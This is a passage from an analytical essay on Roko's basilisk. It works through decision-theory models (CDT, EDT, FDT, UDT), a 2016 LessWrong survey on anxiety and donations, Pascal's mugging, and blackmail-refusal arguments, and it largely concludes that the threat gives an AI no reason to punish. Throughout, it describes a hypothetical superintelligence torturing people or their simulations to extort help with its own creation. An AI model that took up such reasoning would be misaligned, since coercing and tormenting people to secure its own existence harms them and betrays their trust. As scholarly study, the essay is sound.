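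Whether the policy is worthwhile can depend on the size of this moral harm. Suppose again that 10% of people would help without the policy, and that the AI counts only the roughly 150,000 people who die each day before it arrives. The table shows the share of people who would have to help under the policy for its benefits to equal its harms.

| One person's help brings the AI forward by | Tormenting her is as bad as | Share who would have to help |
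|---|---|---|
| One minute (104 lives) | 10 deaths | 18% |
| One minute (104 lives) | 1,000 deaths | 92% |
| One second (1.7 lives) | 10 deaths | 87% |

On these assumptions, the policy is plausible only in the top row, and even there at least eight people in every hundred have to give in. To defend it in the other two rows, Roko would need to count future lives as well, as Bostrom does, or suppose that nearly everyone gives in.

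The AI may refuse to weigh the suffering against the benefits. Yudkowsky held that torture and blackmail are in themselves contrary to ordinary human values, and he thought it obvious that no AI pursuing humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would torture people for this reason. He put the probability of a friendly AI doing so at "~0", and added that he would have built a different AI if he had expected a design to do this. If people would, on reflection, forbid such torture whatever it achieved, no value of *B* could justify it. Roko assumed that the AI would add up gains and losses as a utilitarian does. Without that assumption, his argument fails even if the target can read the AI's program.

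*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* proposes that the AI could lose less by holding a kind of lottery, punishing people only in universes with some rare, randomly distributed feature. In the middle row of the earlier table, the policy gained 0.1 from extra help but lost 0.899. If the AI punished only one refuser in ten, the loss would fall to about 0.09, and the policy would produce a net gain as long as it still persuaded as many people.

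A lottery would probably persuade fewer people. Someone who could barely tell a punishing AI from a harmless one would find it even harder if the AI punished only one refuser in ten, let alone one in a million. A lottery reduces the downside of punishing, but it also tends to reduce the difference between *hP* and *hN*. If that difference was already zero, the AI still gains nothing and should not punish anyone.

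A punisher might also have to worry about more powerful agents. As RationalWiki points out, it could not prove that it was outside a simulation, and whoever was running the simulation might reward or punish it for how it treated the simulated humans. This applies Rolf Nelson's plan for rogue AIs to the punisher. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* considers a rival superintelligence that might take away part of the AI's territory for torturing people. If the expected loss were a millionth of everything the AI could reach, punishment would be worthwhile only if it made the AI's existence more likely by at least that much. The post considers it plausible that punishment could do so. No one has any evidence about how likely such rivals are, but an AI willing to torture people for the sake of tiny probabilities should take this one into account too.

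### Choosing after seeing the boxes

Not every kind of AI would have a reason to punish, even if *B* were large and the target could tell a bluff from a real threat. The AI's situation is closer to a variant of Newcomb's problem than to the original. In the original, the agent chooses without knowing what is in the opaque box, whereas the AI already knows that it exists and can find out who helped before it chooses.

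*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a version in which both boxes are transparent. One contains $1,000. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the other only if it forecast that the agent would take only that box after seeing the money in it.

Suppose the agent sees that both boxes are full. Taking both gets her $1,001,000, and taking one gets her $1,000,000. Under CDT she takes both, as before. Under EDT she now takes both as well. In the original problem, taking both was evidence that the opaque second box was empty, but here she can see the million, so taking both is no longer evidence that it is missing. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the predictor will foresee this, so followers of CDT and EDT will normally find the second box empty.

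An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) leaves the $1,000. She reasons that the predictor has already run the same decision procedure to work out what she would do on seeing a full box, and that the box is likely to be full only if the answer is that she takes it alone. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the two policies compare as follows:

- taking one box on seeing both full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
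- taking both boxes on seeing both full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The first line includes $1,000 because the predictor forecasts only what she would do if she saw both boxes full, as *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) specifies. If the predictor mistakenly leaves the second box empty, she is free to take the other box.

She has seen that the million is there, and she knows she could have the $1,000 too. But she chooses the policy that looks best from a point of view where the contents of the box are still uncertain, and keeps to it.

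Roko's AI would have to go further than the agent who leaves the $1,000, because she can see the million in front of her, while the AI would have to spend resources on punishment when it could see that it had gained nothing. In a closer parallel, the predictor fills the second box only if it forecast that she would leave the $1,000 behind on finding that box empty. If she finds it full, she can take both. A policy of leaving the $1,000 is then worth 0.99 × $1,001,000, or $990,990, and a policy of taking it is worth $11,000 as before. But one time in a hundred, the agent with the better policy finds the second box empty, leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing.

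Many people will think the reasoning goes wrong here, and they can say the same about an AI that punishes people after they have refused. A defender of FDT can answer that an agent with this policy is nearly always rich. That answer works less well for the AI because, even in the case where punishing benefited the AI, 88 out of 100 people refused. The AI would nearly always be in the position of an agent looking at an empty box.

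The AI also has to set aside the fact that the person refused to help. If it takes her refusal as given, no policy can make her any more likely to have helped, so *hP* and *hN* are equal. If her help would only have made the AI more likely to exist, the AI has to set aside the fact that it exists too. Otherwise her help is worth nothing to it, and *B* is zero. It has to judge its policy as though it did not yet know whether anyone would build it, and give weight to histories in which nobody did. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* assumes an AI of this kind, which wants to exist in as large a share of possible worlds as it can. If her help would have made the AI arrive sooner, the AI can take its existence as given and still value the help, but it must still set aside her refusal.

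An AI that began with CDT would have no reason to think this way about the past. It might expect to meet predictors and rewrite itself to do well against them. But the rewrite could improve only the predictions made after it, and Roko's deal started before the AI existed. The same post quotes another LessWrong user who makes the general point that an AI would have reason to prepare itself for acausal deals "that start in the future relative to where you're deciding from".

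## 2014 to 2026: Does the threat change what people do?

In July 2014 the columnist David Auerbach wrote in the online magazine Slate that LessWrong's users were "freaked out" by Roko's basilisk. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that he did not say how many of them accepted the argument. That number matters for LessWrong's reputation and also for the AI's incentive, because an AI can gain by punishing people only if the prospect of punishment gets some of them to help.

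### What readers told a survey in 2016

In 2016, LessWrong's survey of its readers had a section on the basilisk for the first time. That year's survey also covered the blogs that many of those readers had moved to. It ran from 24 March to 1 May and drew 3,083 respondents. Between about 1,470 and 2,080 people answered each question below, and the shares are of those who answered.

| Question | Answer | People | Share |
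|---|---|---|---|
| Do you know the thought experiment? | Yes | 1,521 | 73.2% |
| | Only heard of it | 158 | 7.6% |
| Is Roko's argument correct? | Yes | 75 | 5.1% |
| | Yes, but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons | 339 | 23.1% |
| | No | 1,055 | 71.8% |
| Have you ever felt anxiety about it? | Yes | 142 | 8.8% |
| | Yes, but only because I worry about everything | 189 | 11.8% |
| Are you worrying about it now? | Yes | 29 | 1.8% |
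| | Yes, but only because I worry about everything | 60 | 3.7% |

The survey also asked for the longest time people had spent worrying. Of the 804 who gave a length of time, 711 had never worried for more than an hour. Thirteen had worried for a month or longer, four of them for years. These answers are hard to reconcile with the table, where only 331 people said they had ever felt any anxiety. Some respondents probably counted time spent thinking about the idea, and some may have been joking.

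The organiser was surprised that as many as 5% called the argument correct. In most surveys a few people will agree with almost anything, and eight of the 75 had already said they didn't know what the basilisk was. Only a fifth of respondents had come across the argument in Roko's own post, so many of the others were judging a retelling.

The respondents were volunteers from a community unusually interested in AI and decision theory, so the figures are very weak evidence about the general public. They may also understate the fear among LessWrong readers, since a very frightened person might skip the questions or lie. The organiser found only eight people who skipped the first question on the basilisk but answered the question right after that section, though there is no way to count people who saw the survey and chose not to take it.

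### Anxiety and donations

An AI gains nothing from people's anxiety unless they act on it. The survey also provides some evidence on whether they do, because it included a question about donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the kind of help Roko had in mind.

People who thought the argument correct were about twice as likely to have donated as people who thought it wrong. Those who accepted its structure but not its conclusions were about as likely to have donated as those who rejected it. People who had ever worried about the basilisk were also about twice as likely to have donated as those who never had.

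The survey could not show whether the threat made people donate, because it could not separate fear of the basilisk from worry about AI in general. The organiser suspected that anyone capable of worrying about the basilisk was already worried about AI and gave for that reason. The sums were also small compared with what Roko's AI was supposed to demand, which was all of a person's disposable income. The 75 people who thought the argument correct had given $6,601 in total, or about $88 each, roughly in proportion to their share of respondents. Among people who had worried, the most common gift was $10. The organiser warned that one false answer could distort these amounts.

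Suppose, though, that worry did cause the extra donations. If 10% of people who never worried donate, 20% of those who have worried donate, and a fifth of people have worried, then the basilisk has raised the share of donors from 10% to 12%. With the payoffs used earlier, a rise of that size would make punishing worthwhile, but only if the AI's policy caused it. The respondents worried because of what they had read about the basilisk, and that would have worried them just as much if the future AI were harmless.

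### Who becomes frightened, and why

Reports of serious distress are few and mostly second-hand, like the nightmares Roko mentioned. Gwern Branwen, a writer and long-standing LessWrong user, thought only a few people there took the basilisk very seriously. He found it funny that everyone seemed to know exactly who was affected and how, though they didn't know any such people.

Raemon (2023), a LessWrong moderator, reported in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that about once a month a new user arrived who was worried about the basilisk or something like it. Raemon also knew roughly a hundred people who took acausal trade seriously and were not worried, some of whom worked on making AI safe. A moderator's acquaintances are not a random sample. Still, if the fear came from understanding what a superintelligence would do, we would expect it to be more common among people who had studied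 the subject than among newcomers.

Explanations did not help the newcomers much. When given a reason not to worry, they often replied with a special case it did not cover, and Raemon had never seen anyone go from very worried to not worried. Raemon guessed that many of them were in a loop of anxiety that further thinking sustained, and that exercise, company or a therapist would help them more than another argument.

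If that is right, these people would be just as frightened of a harmless AI, and their fear gives an AI no reason to punish them.

In the survey, too, a person's own tendency to worry seems to account for a good part of the response to the basilisk. Auerbach had suggested that believing in it might be a "referendum on autism". Autistic respondents were somewhat more likely to have felt anxious about it, but the increase was much larger among people with anxiety disorders and especially obsessive-compulsive disorder.

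Religion may account for some of the threat's effect. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler traces the thought experiment's debt to older religious arguments. She treats people's expectations of a superintelligence with its own aims as an example of implicit religion, meaning a secular commitment that takes a religious form. She finds this striking in a community that prizes rationality and looks down on religion. The thought experiment describes a future being that knows what everyone did and punishes those who fell short. People brought up with stories of a last judgment may find such a being easier to fear than an unfamiliar kind of machine. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, told the New York Times in 2025 that expecting AI to bring either utopia or everyone's death was already part of the way towards the dynamics of a doomsday cult.

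Singler interprets how people talk and does not measure what they do. But if she is right, that is another reason to doubt that their fear depends on what any real AI would do. Very many people have feared hell, and they would have feared it just as much if it did not exist.

### The opposite demand

The same New York Times article described Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with a group called the Zizians, as preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. LaSota had written on her blog that she came to expect a coalition of all unfriendly AIs to torture her "until the end of the universe" if she kept trying to save the world.

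Roko's AI would punish people for doing too little to save the world, whereas LaSota feared AIs that would punish her for trying to save it, so nobody could satisfy both kinds of AI.

Pascal's wager has the same weakness. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that it is rational to live as though God exists, because a believer gives up little if there is no God, while an unbeliever risks eternity in hell if there is one. The many-gods objection is that Pascal considered only one god. A different god might send people to hell for worshipping the first, or prefer honest doubters to people who believe out of prudence. The wager therefore gives a reason to believe only to someone who already has grounds for thinking one god likelier than its rivals.

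Even an AI without perverse goals could have reason to threaten people who help a punisher. Suppose either of two AIs with different goals could be built, but not both. Helping the first makes the second less likely, so the second has as much reason to threaten people for helping the first as the first has to threaten them for refusing. Other possible AIs might punish people for failing to stop a cruel AI, or reward those who refused to give in to one.

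The payoffs from the three-outcome game show how opposed threats cancel. Helping alone is worth −2 to the target, and punishment adds −10. Let *a* be the chance of an AI that punishes people who refuse, and *b* the chance of an AI that punishes people who help. Her expected payoff is then −2 − 10*b* if she helps and −10*a* if she refuses.

| *a* | *b* | Value of helping | Value of refusing | What she should do |
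|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | −2 | −3 | Help |
| 30% | 10% | −3 | −3 | Either |
| 30% | 30% | −5 | −3 | Refuse |

She should help only if *a* is more than 20 percentage points above *b*. A 10% chance of an AI that gives refusers a reward worth 10 would count against helping as much as a 10% chance of one that punishes helpers.

The threats cancel less reliably if the punishment is much worse. At −10 million instead of −10, the −2 hardly matters, and she should help if *a* exceeds *b* by more than one in five million. Listing rival AIs is therefore not enough to free her from the threat, because she must also have no good reason to think either kind even slightly more likely than the other. Defenders of the basilisk say she has such a reason, since most AIs would prefer to exist. Their opponents answer that each of those AIs would also prefer its competitors not to exist.

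### Pascal's mugging

If the threatened torture is bad enough, it may seem that even a very faint suspicion that the threat is real should move a rational person to act. Yudkowsky named this kind of reasoning "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In one of his examples, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill a number of people too large to write out if he is refused.

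In 2009 Bostrom turned the problem into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal doubts that he will. The mugger replies that if there is even one chance in a thousand that he is honest, a promise to repay 2,000 times the money makes the deal worthwhile. Whenever Pascal lowers his estimate of the probability, the mugger raises the reward, and Pascal hands over the wallet in return for a promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life.

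Let *p* be the probability that the mugger is telling the truth and *V* the value of what he promises. If paying costs 5, Pascal should pay whenever *p* × *V* is greater than 5, and the mugger can make *V* as large as he likes just by saying so. One remedy is to cap how good or bad any outcome can count as being. Another is to let *p* fall as *V* rises. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a version in which a claim to control the fate of a great many people starts out correspondingly improbable. A practical objection to paying is that a person who pays for this reason can lose everything he owns to anyone with the same story.

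In Roko's scenario, nobody specifies how severe the punishment would be. The target has to imagine it herself, and she can imagine it as terrible as she likes. The AI's decision decades later does not affect how severe a punishment she imagined, unless she could predict that decision in some detail. So even if an AI had a reason to punish people, it would have little reason to be as cruel as they feared. A mild punishment would use fewer resources, and a benevolent AI would also prefer it because it would cause less suffering.

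### When nobody knows which AI is coming

Rival threats also change the incentives of each possible AI. Suppose that a hundred AIs are equally likely to be built, that a person's help would bring forward whichever one arrives, and that people can somehow tell which ones would punish them. Suppose also that 10% of people help if none of the AIs would punish them and 30% help if all of them would, with each AI's policy contributing an equal 0.2 percentage points to the increase.

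If all hundred AIs have a policy of punishing, the one that arrives benefits. It gains 20 per person in extra help and loses 0.7 per person by punishing the 70% who refused. But each AI's policy accounts for only a hundredth of the increase in help, or 0.2 percentage points. An AI that dropped the policy would lose 0.2 per person in help and save about 0.7 in punishments. Each AI would therefore do better by leaving the threat to the others, even though people in this example know far more about future AIs than anyone does now.

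AIs that follow a logical decision theory might avoid this problem. If all hundred reason alike, each may treat its decision as settling what all of them do, as a player does against her copy in the prisoner's dilemma. They would then compare 20 with 0.7 and punish. But this requires them to want the same thing from people. If fifty want people to speed up research and fifty want people to slow it down, the threats cancel out and the group gains nothing by carrying them out. Each AI must also know that the others reason as it does, although ninety-nine of the hundred will never exist.

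### The case that people can be caught

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, which a LessWrong user called Horosphere posted in April 2026, is the fullest recent attempt to show that the threat works on people. Readers voted it down to a score of −8. A few months earlier, Horosphere had asked LessWrong users for a decisive argument against acausal extortion, and did not think anyone had supplied one.

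The post drops Roko's assumption that the AI pursues humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In the post, the basilisk is any superintelligence whose goals require its own existence. The basilisk looks for people who foresaw the threat and torments them, or copies of them, in proportion to how little they did to help create it. It might search the internet for people who considered the argument and defied it, simulate average human minds having the same thoughts, or simulate classes of beings who might have been in a similar position, including aliens.

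Punishing people in proportion improves on Roko's version, which gave someone who could not give everything no reason to give more. But widening the search would take more resources without clearly making the threat more persuasive. An AI that simulated an average mind would be punishing a person who never existed for someone else's decision.

The post's evidence that people can be susceptible to the threat is that many stay disturbed by it, even though they don't want the AI to exist, usually care little about the distant future, and have had others work hard to reassure them. The post also argues that because the argument is simple and general, no one who has understood it can easily claim to be a different kind of person from those who might act on it.

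The survey suggests that this group is small. Even among people who had heard of the basilisk on LessWrong and similar sites, 72% rejected the argument and under 2% said without qualification that they were still worrying about it. The survey was ten years old when the post appeared, and the idea has become better known since, but there are no comparable later figures. The fear's persistence also counts against the post's conclusion, because a fear that no argument can calm does not depend on what the AI will do.

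It is even less clear what they do about their fear. One reader replied that whether anyone is being blackmailed in this way is an empirical question, best approached by finding the people concerned. Horosphere answered that some people do try to appease the basilisk and that the post itself could count as an attempt. In another reply, Horosphere reported being unwilling to contribute to AI alignment (the work of giving AI systems the right goals) "because of the basilisk".

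This is the clearest first-hand report of the threat changing what someone is willing to do. Roko expected the threat to make people spend their money on reducing the risks to humanity, but a person who followed the post's advice would instead speed up AI development and perhaps give up alignment research. Roko himself reacted by arguing that nobody should build such an AI. With responses this varied, it is hard to see how a future AI could count on its policy to produce the help it wanted.

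Another reader suggested testing the idea by writing a program, at least in outline, for an agent that reasons its way into believing it is open to acausal blackmail, and then checking each step. The same reader objected that the post dwelt on how bad torture would be and not on how likely it was. The post had claimed that nothing matters more than avoiding a sufficiently painful torture, even at very low probabilities. The same reasoning appears in Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet.

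The post tries to distinguish the basilisk from Pascal's mugging. It argues that the mugger's powers have no explained origin, whereas a superintelligence might arise on this planet within a few decades and could reasonably be expected to want to exist. It also disputes the idea that rival AIs cancel each other out, because AIs able to compete over people's behaviour should also be able to cooperate. In the earlier discussion, Horosphere had suggested that all the AIs humanity might build could share an interest in being built soon.

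A critic in that discussion pointed out that making one of these AIs more likely makes another less likely. Some would have opposed goals, and some might care about everyone's welfare. The critic also doubted that the basilisk's fame makes it more probable, because what frightens people on a website has very little influence on which AI eventually gets built. Horosphere replied that fame could still influence what the AI chooses to do. That might be true if the AI cared about matching people's expectations, but it gains nothing by matching them unless people would have expected something else from a different AI.

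The post also discusses whether superintelligences might share a norm against harming other minds to get what they want. It raises the concern that the norm would not protect humans because they understand acausal bargaining so poorly, much as humans leave animals out of their own agreements. But this limitation also makes humans poor targets for an acausal threat. If they understand the bargaining too poorly to take part in it, they probably cannot tell an AI that would punish them from one that would not.

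Finally, the post compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma among people. If nobody gave in, no AI would have anything to gain by punishing, but each person may fear holding out while others give in and build the AI. Someone had already answered a version of this worry in the earlier discussion by pointing out that the dilemma arises only if the others build an AI that punishes. People would first have to agree, against everyone's interests, to build that kind and no other.

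## 2015 to 2019: Does refusing every threat remove the reason to make one?

A threatener gains nothing from a target who never gives in, so if he knows that about her, he has no reason to threaten her. This protected Parfit's threat-ignorer, though Parfit denied that the protection made it rational for her to ignore a threat if one was later made. Yudkowsky and others hoped to show that a rational agent would refuse anyway.

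In February 2010, Yudkowsky proposed ignoring all threats of blackmail but responding to offers of trades that benefit both sides. He thought this rule was obviously right but was not sure how to derive it, because it relied on parts of timeless and updateless decision theory (TDT and UDT) that nobody had worked out. In his angry reply to Roko that July, he again called the rule obvious and said the formal proof would have to wait.

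Someone who follows this rule acts as she would have if nobody had threatened her. She doesn't have to oppose the AI, and she can still work on it if she already wanted to. But the AI's policy doesn't affect whether she helps. In the terms used earlier, *hP* equals *hN* for her, so an AI gets no extra help by punishing her.

### The researcher and the virus

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses a blackmail example to test which decision theories support refusing to pay. An AI has grown rich by trading on the stock market. An honest researcher obtains its source code, which lets him predict its behaviour perfectly. He has written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the AI at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the AI can stop it only by paying him $100 million. He will release it only if he is sure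 that the AI will pay.

Suppose the AI follows causal decision theory (CDT) and learns that the researcher has released the virus. Paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so it pays. The researcher foresees this and therefore releases the virus. If the AI had been certain to refuse, he would not have released it.

An AI that follows CDT can solve this problem if it has enough warning. Before the researcher gets its code, it has good reason to rewrite itself to refuse, because the rewrite will cause him to make a different prediction. Soares and Fallenstein therefore added a harder version, the retro blackmail problem, in which the researcher already has a copy of the AI's original code. The AI knows this and can rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. He knows it will have this chance, and he uses the old code to predict what it will do.

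Under CDT, the AI now turns down the rewrite. The researcher's prediction depends on the old copy, which nothing the AI does today can affect. If he releases the virus, the AI will be better off if it can still pay. An AI that was sure he would release it would even spend $49 million to avoid the rewrite, because being able to pay would save it $50 million. The old copy reasons the same way, so the researcher correctly predicts that the AI will pay, and he releases the virus.

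Soares and Fallenstein considered two changes to CDT. The first is to choose a policy and then follow it whatever happens. This works in the original problem, where the researcher's prediction responds to the AI's policy, but not in the retro problem, because choosing a policy now has no causal effect on the old copy.

The second change is to treat the decision as determining what the program does wherever it runs, including in the researcher's model of it. The AI then reasons that if it refuses, the copy will refuse too, and the researcher will not release his virus. UDT combines both changes.

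| How the AI decides | Original problem | Retro problem |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Pays | Pays |
| CDT, but choosing a policy | Refuses | Pays |
| UDT | Refuses | Refuses |

A person living before Roko's AI is in an easier position than the trading AI, because what she resolves today can affect whatever records the future AI uses to work out her character. So even under CDT, she might have reason to become someone who refuses threats, if she can.

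Evidential decision theory (EDT) has a further weakness. Suppose the trading AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would lose it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal asks the AI for $100 million only if there is no scandal and he predicts that it will pay, or there is a scandal and he predicts that it won't. Once the AI gets the request, paying would prove that there is no scandal, so under EDT it pays. But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. The researcher can collect $100 million in the 99.6% of cases where there is no scandal, without threatening anyone.

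### Refusing with the letter in hand

Yudkowsky and Soares turned the first of these problems into a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both himself and his target, and he has written a program to publish it. Publication would be as bad for each of them as losing $1,000,000. Once started, the program stops only if the target sends him $1,000 within 24 hours. He predicts her perfectly, and he starts the program only if he predicts that she will pay when his letter arrives.

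The letter arrives. Agents who follow CDT or EDT compare losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and they pay. An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT), whom Yudkowsky and Soares call Fiona, compares two different hypothetical situations:

- Her decision procedure says to pay when a letter arrives. The blackmailer almost certainly sends one, and she loses $1,000.
- Her decision procedure says to refuse when a letter arrives. The blackmailer almost certainly doesn't send one, and she loses nothing.

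The second is better, so she refuses, even though she is holding the letter.

The rule she follows is

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the act *a* that maximises E[*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)]

*P* is what she believes, *G* is a map of what depends on what, *x* is what she has observed, *V* is how good the outcome is for her, and E is the expected value. The "do" operation sets one item on the map to a chosen value and recalculates everything that depends on it. For each answer her decision procedure could give, she should use her beliefs and observations to work out what the world would be like if the procedure gave that answer. She should then pick the answer with the best expected outcome.

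The equivalent rule for CDT is

CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the act *a* that maximises E[*V* | do(Act = *a*), *x*]

A CDT agent differs from Fiona in two ways. She imagines changing only her physical act, so the blackmailer's prediction stays the same. She also treats *x* as fixed, so the letter has arrived in every situation she considers. Fiona uses the letter only to identify which decision she is making, namely what to do when a letter arrives, so she can consider a world in which it never came.

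She doesn't need a perfect blackmailer. Suppose he wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay 0.09% of the time. As a refuser, she loses $1,000,000 in those cases, which averages $900 and is still better than a certain loss of $1,000. Above an error rate of 0.1% she would pay. (The paper says that she pays at 0.011%, but its own sums suggest that it should say 0.11%.)

Suppose 10,000 people refuse to pay, as Fiona does, and 10,000 people pay. The blackmailer sends letters to all the payers, who lose $10 million in total, and by mistake to nine of the refusers, who lose $9 million in total. The refusers do better as a group, but each of the nine would have been $999,000 better off if she had paid.

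### Is it rational to be one of the nine?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argued that those nine people are making a terrible mistake. In his version, you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not perfectly, and you know you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing will not deter anyone else. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz replied that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". He admitted that neither side could prove its judgment from neutral premises.

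William MacAskill, another philosopher, gave a more extreme example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two boxes. The left box is free, but she can see a bomb in it that will burn her to death. The right box is empty and costs $100. A predictor who died long ago, and who was wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in the left box only because the predictor expected the agent to choose the right one. The agent is the last person in the universe, so her choice will affect nobody else. Under FDT she takes the left box and dies, because a policy of taking it saves $100 in almost every case. MacAskill thought this was plainly wrong, since she knows for certain what each choice will bring.

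Yudkowsky and Soares's main answer is that we should judge a decision theory by how well its followers do overall. Schwarz accepted that purely selfish agents might do better over their lives by following FDT, but he thought it more natural to compare agents facing the same choice. Among people who received the demand for $1, those who pay do much better.

A reader commenting on Schwarz's post quoted another reply, from the LessWrong user dxu. It argued that someone who seems to be holding a blackmail letter might be only a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's reasoning, and almost certainly is if she is someone who refuses blackmail. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. His answer is convincing if the blackmailer predicts people by reasoning about them in general terms. But if the blackmailer runs a conscious simulation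 of the target, she is in the same position as Dr. Evil and cannot be sure that her letter is real.

The two sides disagree about whether refusing is rational, but the threatener's incentive depends only on whether people refuse. Schwarz himself described a person who refuses even under CDT, because she is so proud that she would rather be ruined along with her blackmailer than give him anything. A blackmailer who knows this has as little to gain from threatening her as from threatening Fiona.

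Refusing can also leave someone worse off in other situations. Schwarz's later post *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* imagines a demon who fills the opaque box only for people who would have taken both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes from this demon, but people who would have taken one box in the original get $1,000 and the others get $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares consider problems like this unfair because the demon rewards people for what they would do in a different situation. Schwarz considers it no less fair than Newcomb's problem.

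An AI could similarly single out people who refuse threats. If it did so to frighten others out of refusing, that would be another threat, which people who refuse threats would also ignore.

### When are two processes the same procedure?

Fiona's reasoning assumes that the blackmailer's prediction depends on the same procedure as her decision. This subjunctive dependence is like that between two calculators doing the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it weakens but does not disappear if the blackmailer's model of her is imperfect. They concede that they have no method for discovering such connections from observation, so the rule above requires someone to supply the map *G* in advance.

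MacAskill doubted that there is always a fact about whether two machines compute the same function. He described a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the sign also means negative there, the two calculators compute different functions. If it marks positive numbers there, they compute the same one. The answer depends on how people read the display, so nothing inside the machines can settle it.

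Schwarz raised a related difficulty. If FDT recommends refusing, then Fiona's supposition that it recommends paying is mathematically false. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement, so she could equally conclude that the blackmailer would send her a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical gap and point out that mathematicians often reason sensibly about unproved claims that may turn out to be contradictory.

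He also argued that FDT makes too much depend on other people who share the procedure. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable, so under FDT he has children. One reader objected that the father's decision can't have been the same, since the son's existence depended on it and the father's did not. Schwarz replied that the son only needs reason to believe the decisions were the same.

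These gaps matter more for Roko's scenario than for two copies of one program. A person who imagines a future AI has a rough idea of how it might reason. FDT leaves open whether that idea counts as an approximate version of the AI's own procedure or as a different procedure that is about AIs. The AI would need to know which before it could treat anything the person did as a result of its policy.

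### A blackmailer who threatens regardless

Fiona's refusal protects her because the blackmailer checks how she will respond before he acts. Some blackmailers don't check, and in 2022 a reader of Schwarz's post pointed out that following FDT does not always mean refusing them.

Let *u* be the chance that the blackmailer threatens people regardless of how they would respond, and suppose that otherwise he predicts her response perfectly. If her policy is to pay a demand of *D*, she always gets the letter and loses *D*. If her policy is to refuse and the harm is *H*, she loses *u* × *H* on average. So she should refuse only if *D* is greater than *u* × *H*.

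| Demand | Harm | She refuses if *u* is below |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| $1 | $100,000 | 0.001% |
| $99,000 | $100,000 | 99% |

Schwarz agreed that Fiona might sometimes pay the $1 under FDT, but pointed out that his original objection would still apply if the blackmailer were reliable enough. The calculation also shows that under FDT, unlike the 2010 rule, Fiona pays any demand smaller than the harm if *u* is 1, because refusing cannot then prevent the threat. She would do the same under CDT.

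If people give in to anyone who makes threats whether or not they will work, it is worth becoming that sort of threatener, provided one does so before the targets settle how they will respond. Targets can try to remove this incentive by refusing these threateners too, but then they suffer the threatened harm whenever they meet one.

Refusing threats would also not deter an AI that punished people because its builders made it that way or because it wanted them to suffer, since it would punish them regardless of how they would respond. Roko's argument doesn't rely on either motive.

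A threatener might also threaten everyone because he cannot tell the refusers from the rest. In the three-outcome game, he gains from this as long as more than one target in six complies. A single refuser does not remove his incentive when many others give in, and he may still punish her.

A future AI with good records could be more selective. It has no reason to punish people who would have refused to help whatever it did. It might gain from a policy of punishing only those who would have helped if they had expected punishment, but who wrongly guessed that the AI was harmless. That group would be empty if people could predict the AI perfectly. The group could be large if people predict the AI badly, but then the policy brings in little help.

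### Threats, offers and what would have happened otherwise

Yudkowsky's rule requires a person to tell a threat from an offer. This is hard because the same proposal often fits both descriptions. In the 2010 discussion, one reader gave the example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Someone who could make 1,000 paperclips but offers it 100 might equally be threatening to withhold the other 900.

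Distinguishing a threat from an offer requires a baseline. Wei Dai suggested using what each party would do if it made no attempt to influence the other. A threat leaves the other party worse off than this baseline if it refuses, while an offer leaves it better off if it accepts. He admitted that he had not worked out whether anyone could define this rigorously. Another reader replied that "doing nothing" seems like a natural baseline to humans, but that nothing in decision theory singles it out from the other things that might have happened.

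Whether a proposal is a threat also depends on the motive behind it. Suppose an AI is torturing a billion beings and will stop if you pay it. If it started in order to get your money, it is blackmailing you. If it tortures them because it enjoys doing so, it would have tortured them anyway, and its proposal to stop is a trade that benefits both of you. But an AI might have made itself enjoy torture a billion years ago so that it could make such proposals later. To apply the rule, you would have to know why the AI has its desires.

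In Roko's scenario, the AI's policy of tormenting people who didn't help is a threat on almost any reasonable baseline, because an AI that isn't cruel would have no reason to torment them if doing so could not influence them. A person who follows the rule of refusing every threat therefore ignores it.

Milder policies are harder to classify as threats or offers. Suppose an AI gives a wonderful life to everyone who helped create it and nothing to anyone else. This is an offer if the AI is indifferent to people and would otherwise have given nothing to anyone. It is a threat if the AI is benevolent and would otherwise have given everyone a wonderful life, because it is then penalising those who didn't help. A person deciding whether to respond would need to know what the AI would have done if it had not been trying to get people's help.

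### Rewarding the people who helped

An AI that wanted help from people in the past could reward those who helped and leave the others alone. People who ignore threats can still accept such an offer, so their policy of refusing threats doesn't remove the AI's reason to make it.

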